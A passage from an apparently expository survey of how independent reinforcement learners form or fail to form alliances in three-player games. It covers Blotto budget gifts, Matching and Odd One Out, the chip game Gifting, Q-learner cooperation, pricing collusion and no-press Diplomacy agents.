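B benefits only if C sees the gift and responds to it. Kovenock and Roberson show that no giver could gain if C divided its budget before the gift or at the same time. The middle column of the table shows this case, which is also the result of fixing C's strategy, as the definition of an alliance dilemma requires. C would do better if it could convince B that it would ignore any gift, because B would then keep its budget and C would keep 9.84.

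If C responds to B's gift within the same episode, a naive learner in B's position could discover the higher reward by trial and error, because it directly follows the gift. If C adapts only by learning over many episodes, B's update would include the immediate loss but not the later gain.

### How far the mutual benefit extends

Gifts of this kind flow only from the player with more budget relative to the value of its contests, and only while that remains true. In the example, B can give away at most about 0.47. Beyond that, B would become the easier target for its contests' value, and C would turn on it. Kovenock and Roberson also found that the giver's willingness is always what limits these alliances, since the receiver is happy to accept any gift that the giver gains from making. Where C outspends A but not B, as in the example, B gains from a small gift exactly when

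(X_A + X_B)/X_C > 2 · √(φ_B X_A / (φ_A X_B)),

where each X is a player's budget and φ_A and φ_B are the values of the two sets of contests. Here the left side is 1.6 and the right side about 1.05.

Both players can gain from a gift even if part of it is lost in transit. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) studies transfers in which only a fraction of each gift arrives. However small that fraction, there are games in which both players gain, but destroying part of one's own budget never helps both. By the paper's formula, about 55% of B's gift would have to reach A in the example for both to gain.

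The players may also misjudge each other's strength. Hakobyan and colleagues ask when a gift is certain to benefit both players if they know a budget only to within some percentage. In the example, a sufficiently small gift is safe if A and B know C's budget to within about 24%. The margin can't be larger because C might be weaker than expected. If C's budget were below 0.76, C would send everything against A, so B would already be winning all its contests and could only lose by giving. Errors about the ally matter less in this example. If A and B know C's budget exactly, their estimates of each other's budgets can be off by up to about 74%.

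Some games have a safe gift at any level of uncertainty below 100%, although the set of such games shrinks as uncertainty grows. This assumes that C observes every budget exactly and responds optimally. If C overlooked or misjudged the gift, B would lose the protection it was counting on.

Budget gifts alone help both players in only a limited set of games. Shah and Marden (2026), in *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, add a second kind of transfer, in which one player stops competing for some of its contests and leaves them to its ally. Combining the two kinds makes both players better off in almost every game. The model assumes that players carry out any exchange they agree on. In practice, a player who hands over budget in return for contests needs its ally to stay out of them afterwards, so some of these exchanges may bring back the problem of trust.

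The same problem appears when the allies aim for the highest joint payoff. In almost every game, some budget transfer raises the total that A and B win, but it often leaves one of them with less than before. That player would agree only if the other could commit to sharing the winnings. Kovenock and Roberson found that when players can make such binding promises, transfers take place for almost all starting budgets. Otherwise, players are limited to transfers that leave the giver no worse off.

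## What does gradient learning do, step by step, in these games?

When players cannot make binding promises and giving a gift does not benefit the giver on its own, a naive learner learns only from its own reward. Suppose again that C always plays 0 while A and B learn. A cooperates with probability x and B with probability y. Cooperating means choosing a different action from C in Matching and the same action as C in Odd One Out.

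In Matching, A's expected payoff and its slope in x are

V_A = y/2 + (1 − x)(1 − y)/3

∂V_A/∂x = −(1 − y)/3

If B differs from C, A gets 1/2 whatever it does. If B matches C, A gets 1/3 by matching too and nothing by differing. In Odd One Out, the corresponding formulas are

V_A = y − 2xy/3

∂V_A/∂x = −2y/3

Here A can win something only if B matches C. It then gets 1 by differing and 1/3 by matching.

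Neither slope is ever positive, so A never gains by cooperating more. Defection is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than cooperation and sometimes better. The two actions tie only if B is certain to cooperate in Matching, or certain to defect in Odd One Out. B's formulas are the same with x and y swapped, so if both learners start with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, both begin to move away from the alliance.

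### Following the updates

Suppose both learners start at 0.5, treat the probability itself as the parameter, and use a step size of δ = 0.3. In Matching, each update multiplies the probability of defecting by 1.1. In Odd One Out, each update multiplies the probability of cooperating by 0.8.

| Updates | Matching: x and y | Matching: payoff to A and to B | Odd One Out: x and y | Odd One Out: payoff to A and to B |
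|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.326 | 0.40 | 0.293 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.32 | 0.252 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.313 | 0.20 | 0.177 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.08 | 0.079 |

The payoffs fall at first even though each learner moves in the direction that raises its own payoff. In Odd One Out, A's first update would raise its payoff from 0.333 to 0.367 if B stayed at 0.5. But B makes the same update, and A ends up with 0.293.

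In Matching, the payoffs recover because all three players end up choosing 0 and sharing the prize equally, although A and B would have earned 1/2 each by always differing from C. In Odd One Out, the learners' payoffs keep falling towards 0. After eight updates, C takes 84% of the prize without changing its strategy.

Suppose A and B in Odd One Out each match C with the same probability x, randomising independently. Each then earns x − 2x²/3, which peaks at 3/8 when x = 3/4. This beats always matching C, which earns each of them 1/3, because in 3/8 of the rounds exactly one of them differs from C and wins everything. But naive learners don't stay at 3/4, because the slope of each player's payoff in its own probability, with the other's held fixed, is −1/2 there. If both start at 0.95, their payoffs rise until x reaches 0.75, then fall as both keep lowering x.

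Hughes and colleagues traced these paths for learners with softmax policies and found the same end points. A softmax policy gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities that never quite reach 0 or 1. Adjusting the scores instead of the probabilities changes the speed of learning but not its direction. If a single score controls x, a small update changes x by x²(1 − x)² times as much as it would if the learner adjusted x directly. Learning is therefore sixteen times slower at x = 0.5, and far slower near 0 or 1.

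In Matching, every starting point except the alliance itself led both learners to copy C. A nearly complete alliance lasts longer because the slope shrinks as the partner becomes more reliable. If A and B both start at 0.99 and learn as in the table, they stop cooperating after 49 updates, compared with 8 when they start at 0.5. If both cooperate with probability exactly 1, the slope is zero and neither moves. But any occasional defection, such as when a learner tries actions at random, gives the other a reason to defect more.

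### Why small differences matter in Odd One Out

Hughes and colleagues also found that the learners' paths in Odd One Out depend heavily on their starting points and learning rates. This follows from the formulas, in which each learner's probability of cooperating falls faster the more the other cooperates. If the steps are small and the probabilities are the parameters, x² − y² stays constant while x and y both fall, so the less cooperative learner reaches 0 first. The other then stops changing, because its slope is proportional to its partner's cooperation.

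Suppose A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.4. Both fall until B reaches 0 and A reaches 0.3, and they stay there. A then matches C in 30% of rounds, and in those rounds B is the odd one out and wins the whole prize. B averages 0.3 per round, C averages 0.7, and A gets nothing. Even if B starts at 0.49, A is still at about 0.10 when B reaches 0, so the gap between them grows from 0.01 to about 0.10.

Learning speed has a similar effect. If both start at 0.5 but B learns twice as fast, B stops cooperating while A still cooperates with probability 0.35. B then earns 0.35 on average, slightly more than at the start, and A earns 0.

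With softmax policies, both learners' probabilities of cooperating eventually approach 0, but one learner can exploit the other for a very long time first. If A starts at 0.95 and B at 0.90, A's probability is still about 0.82 when B's has fallen to 0.01. At that point, B wins about 82% of the prize and A wins almost none. A hardly learns from this because its own action barely affects its reward while B defects.

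### Three learners

A stubborn player simplifies the analysis, but in self-play all three players learn. In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues work this out for Odd One Out. Let x, y and z now be the probabilities that A, B and C play 0. C's expected payoff is

V_C = xy(1 − 2z/3) + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 + 2z)/3

and its slope in z is 2(1 − x − y)/3. C therefore moves towards 0 if A and B play 0 less than half the time on average, and towards 1 if they play it more than half the time. A and B follow the same rule.

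If all three flip fair coins, every slope is zero, but this resting point is unstable. If all three lean slightly towards 0, they drift back to 1/2. But any difference between two of them grows, because the slope for x minus the slope for y is 2(x − y)/3. With the same step size as before, each update widens the gap by 20%.

Suppose A, B and C start by playing 0 with probabilities 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47. After 17 updates, A always plays 0, C always plays 1 and B plays 0 with probability 0.57. B always matches one of the others, so it gets nothing and its slope is zero. On average, A gets 0.43 of the prize and C gets 0.57.

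This outcome fits the definition of an alliance, since A and C each earn more than 1/3 at B's expense. But each only moved away from the action that the other two players favoured, and neither has learned to help the other. Tiny differences at the start decided who was left out.

With softmax policies, this arrangement doesn't last. A and C never become completely predictable, so B's gradient is very small but not zero, and B drifts towards the action it already plays more often. Hughes and colleagues describe the result as one player converging to 0, another to 1, and the third to either. In the example, B joins A at 0 and C wins nearly everything.

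A and B are then in the alliance dilemma. If A alone switches to 1, it matches C and B wins, so A still gets nothing. The same is true for B. A would lose nothing by helping B, but A's update depends only on its own reward, which the switch doesn't change.

In matching with three learners, by contrast, C's slope is (x + y − 1)/3, so each player moves towards the action that the others favour. Differences between players shrink, and any shared preference for one action grows. From the same starting point of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.47, after 28 updates all three players always play 1 and get 1/3 each. No pair has formed an alliance, and a player that switches to the other action on its own gets 0.

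### What the update leaves out

The slopes above are calculated with the co-players' policies held fixed. Garrido-Merchán notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that this is exact only while the co-players are not learning.

For two players, Foerster and colleagues wrote down what a learner would have to add in order to look one update ahead. Suppose B is a naive learner with step size η. A changes its policy, which changes the slope that B follows, and B's next policy then affects A's reward. The extra term in A's gradient is approximately

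η · (∂V_A/∂y) · (∂²V_B/∂x∂y)

The middle factor measures how much A gains if B cooperates more. The last factor measures how A's policy changes what B learns.

In Matching, the extra term is η(1 + 2x)/18, which is always positive because defection becomes less attractive to B when A cooperates more. At x = y = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the term is 0.03, too small to offset the naive slope of −0.17. But once both players cooperate with a probability above about 0.86, the term outweighs the naive slope, and two learners that both included it would move towards the alliance.

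In Odd One Out, the extra term is −(2η/3)(1 − 2x/3), which is always negative. B gains most from defecting when A is cooperative, so A slows B's defection by cooperating less. Looking one update ahead would therefore make A defect even faster. Omitting the extra term matters in both games, but including it for a single update favours cooperation only in Matching. A's policy is just one fixed probability, so A cannot respond to B's cooperation by cooperating.

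*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the calculation to a series of updates. The full gradient has one part for the agent's current policy, one for the effect of that policy on the agent's own later learning, and one for its effect on what the agent's peers learn. A naive learner uses only the first part. Methods that include the effect on peers are called opponent shaping.

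### When learners with memory cooperate

The learners so far had no memory of earlier rounds, but memory alone doesn't lead naive learners to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues trained naive learners on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and let them remember the previous round. The reward per round was −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and the learners averaged −1.98 over 50 training runs.

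Other independent learners with memory do cooperate under some conditions. Most of the evidence comes from Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a small probability ε it explores by choosing at random. After each round, it moves the Q-value of the action it took towards the reward it received plus d times the highest Q-value in the next situation. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

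Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that two Q-learners cooperate most in the Prisoner's Dilemma when their learning rate is low and their discount factor is high. Such players keep much of what they have learned and give weight to the future. Short-sighted players with a low learning rate still cooperate to some extent. Across much of the remaining range of the two parameters, both players always defect.

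The strategy behind the cooperation is called win-stay, lose-shift. A player cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. After a single defection, both players therefore defect once and then cooperate again.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives how much weight, d, players have to give the next round's payoff relative to the current one for cooperation to be stable. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give its co-player a benefit b. A player that defects against win-stay, lose-shift saves c now but loses b − c in the next round, when both defect. Cooperation is therefore stable if d is greater than c/(b − c). With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, d has to exceed 1/4.

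A harsher strategy, which never cooperates again after a defection, requires only d > c/b, or d > 1/5 in the example. But it breaks down easily when players explore, because one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last action, is not stable for these learners because the best reply to it is either to always cooperate or to always defect, depending on d.

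Geng and colleagues proved that a set of policies is stable if each prescribed action is strictly better for the player than the alternative. This condition applies to actor-critic learning as well as Q-learning. Without memory, cooperation doesn't meet it in either Matching or Odd One Out, because defecting is always at least as good.

Foerster and colleagues' payoffs correspond to a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, so the condition for win-stay, lose-shift would require d to exceed 1, which no discount factor does. Their learners therefore could not have settled on this strategy, and their failure is weak evidence about games with more generous payoffs.

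A stable cooperative strategy is of no use if the learners never find it. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two Q-learners can get from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift if their initial estimates are suitably optimistic. Without exploration, the path is as follows:

1. Both players defect, and the estimated value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards its true level. Eventually it drops below the optimistic estimate for cooperating, so the players try cooperation.
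2. They now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This lowers the estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation.
3. When that value falls below the estimate for cooperating, they cooperate after mutual cooperation too, and keep doing so.

With a little exploration and a small learning rate, the agents still reach a cooperative strategy with high probability. But in simulations with an exploration rate of 0.2, no run led to cooperation.

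The proof relies on both players using the same Q-table. Without exploration, they always switch actions at the same time, so neither ever cooperates alone. This removes the fear of being the only cooperator, which makes cooperation hard in Matching. Two agents that learn separately can switch at different times, so they still face that risk.

Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied separate learners that never stop exploring. Such learners keep moving between strategies, so the question becomes how much of the time they cooperate. Meylahn and Schäfer compared how easily random fluctuations dislodge the players from win-stay, lose-shift and from constant defection. They predict that cooperation dominates if the discount factor exceeds

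2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)])

where R, S, T and P are the usual four payoffs. With very little exploration and the payoffs that Geng and colleagues use, this comes to 2c/(b − c), exactly twice the level at which win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable. With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, cooperation is possible when d is above 1/4 but should dominate only above 1/2.

Tests of the formula covered 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The formula scored about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and always making the same prediction scores at most 0.5. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most rounds, and 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near and above the threshold, there were also many rounds in which only one learner cooperated, split evenly between the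 two learners.

These results show that independent learners don't always defect in social dilemmas, but they apply less broadly to alliances. If C stubbornly plays 0 in every round, A and B are in a repeated two-player game, and the condition for win-stay, lose-shift becomes d > (T − R)/(R − P), where d is the discount factor. In Matching, the right-hand side is 0 because a player gains nothing by exploiting its partner, so win-stay, lose-shift could sustain the alliance at any positive discount factor. In Odd One Out, it is 2, which d can't exceed, so this strategy can never sustain mutual cooperation.

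Even in Matching, the alliance would depend on C continuing to play 0. While A and B play 1 and C plays 0, C gets nothing but could get 1/3 by switching to 1. If C learns to switch, A and B have to move to 0 together to regain their advantage, and whichever moves first gets nothing.

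## What happened when deep learning agents could exchange gifts?

In Matching and Odd One Out, all players move at once, so a player can repay help only in a later round. Hughes and colleagues also tested a longer game, Gifting, in which players take turns and can repay each other before the game ends.

Three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player must either give one of its original chips to another player or discard it. Players keep the chips they receive, so after 15 turns they hold only chips that others gave them. The player with the most chips gets a payoff of 1, which is shared equally if there is a tie.

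A player has to give up the chip anyway, so the only disadvantage of a gift is that it puts the receiver ahead, but a lead of one chip can win the whole prize.

### One chip each

With one chip per player, the game is small enough to work out by hand. A moves first, then B, then C.

| What happens | Final chips of A, B, C | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All three discard | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| A gives to B, B gives to A, C discards | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
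| A gives to B, B discards, C discards | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

If C always discards, A and B face a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1/2, T = 1, S = 0 and P = 1/3. The dilemma isn't strict, because A and B together take the whole prize whether or not B returns the gift.

Because the players move in turn, fear applies to A, which has to give first and may get nothing back. B sees the gift before it moves, so it can return a chip without risk, but greed is a reason not to, since reneging doubles its payoff.

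Suppose A gives its chip to B with probability x, and B returns a gift with probability y. If B otherwise discards, the payoffs and their slopes are

V_A = (1 − x)/3 + xy/2, with slope y/2 − 1/3 in x

V_B = (1 − x)/3 + x(1 − y/2), with slope −x/2 in y

A learns to give more often only while B returns more than two thirds of A's gifts, but B learns to return fewer whenever A gives at all. Giving therefore stops even if B returns most gifts at first. For example, if x starts at 0.5 and y at 0.9, again with a step size of 0.3, A gives slightly more often for three updates. By then B returns fewer than two thirds of the gifts, so A gives less and less until it stops at the fourteenth update.

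Untrained agents start from a worse position because they act roughly at random. If B and C each choose with equal probability among discarding and the two possible gifts, A averages 0.48 by discarding and 0.26 by giving. A learner in any seat therefore learns early that discarding is better than giving, long before it could find out whether anyone reciprocates.

### Three learners, and two learners with a bot

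Hughes and colleagues trained A2C agents on the version with five chips. The agents had recurrent memory, which let their choices depend on earlier turns. The team assigned seats at random and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Gifting fell to zero, and the games ended in three-way draws worth 1/3 to each player.

The team then replaced one of the three agents with a bot that copied the first learner's behaviour. This time the first learner took up gifting and exchanged chips with the bot. The two drew with each other, so they got 1/2 each and the third player got nothing.

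The one-chip formulas explain both results. If the co-player always returns a gift, y stays at 1 and the slope for giving is 1/6, so a naive learner moves steadily towards giving. But y falls when the co-player is also a naive learner.

The bot experiment also rules out some more mundane explanations for the failure. The learner's network, memory and end-of-game reward were good enough for it to learn a beneficial exchange, but it needed a partner that already reciprocated gifts.

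Hughes and colleagues concluded that independent learning can adapt to existing reciprocity but cannot create it. The experiments support this for A2C agents that learn Gifting together, but the general claim is open to several objections.

### Does the known end of the game explain the failure?

Every game of Gifting lasts 15 turns, which could undermine cooperation whatever the learning rule. In the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players defect because cooperating can't benefit them later. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, notes that constant defection is the only equilibrium outcome when the number of rounds is fixed.

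But selfish learners also defect when they don't know which round will be the last. Baker trained pairs on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that stopped with probability 0.1 after each round, and they converged to constant defection. The test was fairly hard, since the payoffs (R = 2, T = 4, S = −2, P = 0) make the strategy win-stay, lose-shift unstable at any discount factor below 1. Cooperation backed by permanent punishment would have been stable, but the learners didn't learn it.

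Learners can also cooperate when the game has a fixed length. Weis and colleagues trained A2C agents on games of exactly 100 rounds. Agents that played only against another learner ended up defecting, while agents that played half their games against a varied set of fixed strategies came to cooperate. Both groups played the same number of rounds, so game length cannot explain the difference. However, the team considers 100 rounds long enough for its small networks to behave as if the game had no end, which might not be true of five rounds.

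Theory also leaves some room for cooperation. Baker cites a 1982 result by Kreps and colleagues that players often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length if they are unsure whether the other player is rational or plays tit-for-tat. A learner that trains against a fixed tit-for-tat player defects only on the last step. Such a pair misses only the final exchange because the game has a known end, whereas the agents in Gifting gave up every exchange.

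Gifting also differs from a two-player dilemma because a third player can react to a betrayal. Suppose A and B exchange chips in each round and C discards. If B keeps A's first chip and returns nothing, B has one chip and the others have none. A and C can then overtake B and share the prize by giving each other two of their remaining chips. If B reneges in the second round instead, A and C can still overtake B by giving each other enough chips to finish with three each against B's two. If B waits until the third round or later, C can no longer catch up. An early betrayal is therefore risky for B if A and C can trust each other, but they face the same dilemma that A and B did.

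### Would another algorithm have done better?

Hughes and colleagues trained only A2C agents. Baker's selfish agents used a different policy gradient method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), and also failed to form alliances. In one game, Prisoner's Buddy, five players each choose a partner or sit out. Two players who choose each other get 2 each. A player whose choice isn't returned gets −2, the player it chose gets 1, and a player who sits out gets 0. The selfish agents formed no teams and averaged 0.

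The agents faced much the same problem as the first giver in Gifting. If the co-players choose at random among their five options, a player who chooses somebody has that choice returned one time in five and loses 1.2 on average. Sitting out is better, and once everyone sits out, nobody is available as a partner. The agents failed even though Prisoner's Buddy isn't zero-sum and four of the five could have gained without taking anything from the fifth.

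Baker's other team game, Oasis, is closer to Gifting. Three agents compete in a simulated physical environment with enough food for two, and they can attack one another. Two agents could gang up on the third and keep the food, but when the agents were selfish, all three died almost equally often.

Other independent learners do learn to cooperate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. This is a direct counterexample to the general claim, since neither player starts with a reciprocal strategy. They observed the same change in a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. The network first played against a random opponent and then against itself, while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It began by always defecting and reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 updates.

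Pricing offers more evidence, because sellers that learn independently may settle on high prices without any agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared Q-learning, deep Q-networks, soft actor-critic and PPO. Q-learning led to collusion in every market model, while the deep learning methods sometimes led to competitive prices. On-policy methods, which learn only from experience gathered with their current policy, colluded less than the others. A2C is an on-policy method, so Hughes and colleagues may have picked one of the algorithms less likely to form an alliance.

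Such behaviour also occurs outside simulations. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where several competitors used them.

Colluding sellers resemble allies because they gain at their customers' expense. But the customers in these models follow a fixed rule for how much to buy at each price, so they act like a third player that never adapts. In Gifting, the third player also learns, and might outbid one of the allies or break up the exchange. Neither the pricing results nor the Prisoner's Dilemma results show that Q-learners would form alliances in Gifting.

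Weis and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss because it concerns A2C itself. A2C learned to defect or to cooperate depending on its training partners. Each partner followed a randomly drawn rule for responding to the previous round. These rules weren't designed to reciprocate, but some would have rewarded cooperation by chance. The agents then cooperated with other learners as well. Like the learner in Gifting, which had the bot, they had some existing reciprocity to learn from, but they also learned to reciprocate with partners that didn't do so at first.

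### Would it help to recognise a cheat?

Agents in Gifting keep no identity from one game to the next, so if one reneges, the others can only punish it in the few turns left in that game.

Reputation can make a large difference to whether selfish agents cooperate. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of selfish Q-learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, every agent saw the others' most recent moves and chose a partner. The agents first learned to defect, then learned to pick out cooperators, at first mainly to exploit them. After about 5,000 episodes, exploitation declined as agents began to punish it. After about 15,000, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents had adopted something like tit-for-tat. With random pairing, the agents learned to defect and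 never stopped.

In this experiment, agents that cooperated attracted more partners and so had more chances to earn a reward. Gifting also allows partner choice, since a giver decides who receives its chip, but this form is weaker because the giver can base its decision only on the current game. The first giver has no information to base it on.

Knowing who a co-player is can also undermine cooperation. In a variation on their experiment, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of a game whether it was facing another learner or a fixed strategy, and which strategy if it was fixed. The agents then went back to mutual defection. An agent with this label can decide in advance how to treat its co-player instead of judging it by its behavior, so the co-player loses a way to influence it. A lasting record of who repaid gifts might help in Gifting, but a label that only identifies a co-player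 as a fellow learner might not.

### More than one equilibrium

Universal discarding is a robust equilibrium in Gifting because any player that gave a chip away would make the receiver the winner and reduce its own payoff from 1/3 to 0.

It isn't the only equilibrium. In the one-chip game, C moves last, and once A has given its chip to B, C can win only if B gives it a chip. If B returns A's gift or discards, C gets 0 whatever it does but can still decide who wins, which board-game players call being a kingmaker. If B has reneged, C can give its chip to A, which makes A and B tie.

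| B's move after A's gift | C's move | Payoffs of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a chip | Discards | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Discards | Discards | 0, 1, 0 |
| Discards | Gives to A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Gives to C | Discards | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |

If C always punishes a reneging player in this way, B gets 1/2 whether or not it returns the gift, so it gains nothing by cheating. A also gets 1/2 in both cases, more than the 1/3 it would get by discarding. A giving the gift and B returning it is then an equilibrium.

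The exchange is fragile because B also gets 1/2 by giving its chip to C, which would leave A with nothing. C can make returning the gift the better choice for B by sometimes favouring B after a completed exchange. Suppose C gives its chip to B in 20% of those cases, and to A in 90% of the cases where B discards. B then averages 0.60 by returning the gift, 0.55 by discarding and 0.50 by giving to C, while A averages 0.40 by giving. A and B now strictly prefer the exchange, and C still has nothing to gain by acting differently after the gift.

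C can play this role only because it moves last. If B gave a chip to C instead, C would keep its lead and win, and nobody would be left to punish it. In the longer game, this limitation applies only near the end.

Gifting thus has at least two kinds of equilibrium, and the learners reached the kind without alliances. They failed partly because of equilibrium selection. An outcome that was better for two of the players was also stable, but learning didn't lead to it. Bertrand and colleagues make the same point about Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the learning dynamics determine which of several equilibria the players reach.

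*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a common weakness of reinforcement learning, which often settles on a socially worse equilibrium when several exist. "Gifting" here means that agents give away part of their reward, and is unrelated to the chip game. The paper studies games where one equilibrium gives the players more in total. No equilibrium can do that in a zero-sum game, and in the chip game C is clearly better off when everyone discards.

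This gives C a reason not to punish. When C is willing to punish, A gives its chip away and C ends up with nothing. If A expected C to let B cheat unpunished, A would discard its chip and C would get 1/3. So C would benefit from a reputation for never punishing, even though it loses nothing by punishing once A has made the gift.

A naive learner playing C ignores this. Its expected payoff in the one-chip game is (1 − x)/3, where x is again the probability that A gives to B. The slope with respect to C's own willingness to punish is zero, so C doesn't learn from its reward to punish more or less. A learner that looked one update ahead would learn to punish less, because punishment encourages A to give. Taking account of how others learn would therefore work against the alliance here.

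C has no reward to guide its response to cheating, so its response depends on chance and on what it has learned in other situations. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an agent that has learned to discard in most of them will probably discard in this one too, which would leave B's cheating unpunished. If C instead punished cheating more than two thirds of the time, A would gain by giving even to a B that always reneged. Contracts, which Hughes and colleagues later added to Gifting, make the exchange binding, so it doesn't depend on how C responds.

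Other multi-player games have the same difficulty with indifferent players. Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, give an example in which player 2 chooses between two moves and gets 4 from either, while player 1 gets 6 from one and 1 from the other. Player 1 can't tell from the payoffs which move player 2 will choose. The standard search method for such games, maxⁿ, assumes one of them, so it may lead player 1 into a move that is far worse than it looks.

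Sturtevant and Bowling measured how much wrong assumptions about other players can hurt results in a three-player version of the card game Spades, with all cards visible. Players say in advance how many tricks they will take, and the scoring penalises those who take too many. They compared players who tried to avoid extra tricks with players who took as many as they could. The cautious players won 74.7% of the games when each kind correctly assumed what the other wanted, but only 44.0% when each assumed that everyone shared its own goal.

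Their remedy was a search method that keeps track of every outcome a co-player might plausibly choose and uses the co-players' moves to narrow down their preferences. A player deciding whether to make the first gift in Gifting needs similar information about whether the receiver will repay the gift and, if not, what the third player will do.

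## Does the failure recur in larger games such as Diplomacy?

A player in Gifting has three choices per turn, while a player in the board game Diplomacy often has more than 10²⁰ and can hardly win without help from other players.

Diplomacy is a game without dice in which seven players each command one of the European powers of the early 20th century. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Players can keep as many units as they have centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. Each turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal the orders at the same time.

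All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so a unit needs support from a neighbouring unit to push out another. The supporting unit may belong to a different player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. If France and Germany each send a unit to Burgundy, neither gets in. If a second French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France outnumbers Germany and takes the province. Germany then needs Italy's help to keep France out, because the support fails if Italy attacks Marseilles in the same turn.

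In the no-press version of Diplomacy, players may not send messages, but they can still signal through their orders. For example, a player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's move.

Most of the studies below use a scoring rule that, if nobody reaches 18 centres, gives each player a share of the prize proportional to the square of its number of centres. The shares add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. Suppose two allies finish with 14 centres each and a third player has the other 6. Each ally gets 46%, far above the 14.3% each player would get from an equal split among all seven. But if one ally seizes three centres from the other just before the end, it gets 65% and its partner 27%. The allies therefore have a motive to betray each other, as in Odd One Out.

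### Support between players after self-play

In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet, the first deep learning agent for the game. They first trained a network to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games, then continued with self-play using A2C, the method that Hughes and colleagues used in Gifting. One network played all seven powers. Its reward combined the final result with a point for each supply centre gained and a penalty for each one lost, so helping a co-player earned nothing directly.

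The team then ran 1,000 games with each version of the agent and measured the share of support orders that went to another player's unit, and the share of those that were effective. A support order was effective if the attack or defence would have failed without it. Multiplying the two shares gives the rate of effective support for other players, expressed here per 1,000 support orders.

| Players | Supports given to other players | Share of these that were effective | Effective ones per 1,000 supports |
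|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| Humans without messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| Humans with private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |

After self-play, the agents supported each other more often, but useful support fell by about a third. Paquette and colleagues see this as consistent with the failure of naive policy gradient learners to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. This is plausible because a unit that supports another player gives up its own move, and a naive learner has no reason to keep a skill that mainly benefits others.

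The effective share is an imperfect measure of cooperation, however. Human players without messages had a lower share than the imitation agent, although they gave more useful support overall. Signalling may be one reason. A NeurIPS peer reviewer of *No-Press Diplomacy* (2019) pointed out that people sometimes support a move that is certain to succeed, just to show that they want an alliance, and the measure counts such support as ineffective. Some of the extra support after self-play could also have been signalling, but the experiment did not test for it.

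Loss of skill alone could also explain why the network supported other players more often but less effectively, since its orders may have become less suited to the position. A version of the network that received no information about the board gave 12.1% of its supports to other players, and only 0.6% of these were effective.

The experiment also doesn't show whether losing useful support made the agent weaker. One self-play agent among six imitation agents won 14.0% of games, while one imitation agent among six self-play agents won 6.2%. The same reviewer objected that these games don't show which agent was stronger, because the self-play agent had started from the imitation agent and so had been able to train against it. Another reviewer warned that agents trained by self-play may implicitly collude with their own copies, which puts any lone outsider at a disadvantage.

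### A different learning method, and mixed results

Anthony and colleagues confirmed that A2C did little to improve an imitation agent at Diplomacy, and developed an alternative, best response policy iteration. It also starts from a network that imitates people, then repeats these steps:

1. In each position, sample some candidate actions for a player and some likely actions for its co-players.
2. Estimate how well each candidate would do against the sampled co-player actions, and choose the best.
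3. Play many games in which everyone chooses this way, then train the networks to imitate the choices and predict the results.

Some versions take the co-players' actions from the latest network, and others take them from a mixture of all the earlier networks, an approach known as fictitious play. Either way, like a naive learner, the method ignores how co-players will learn from its response.

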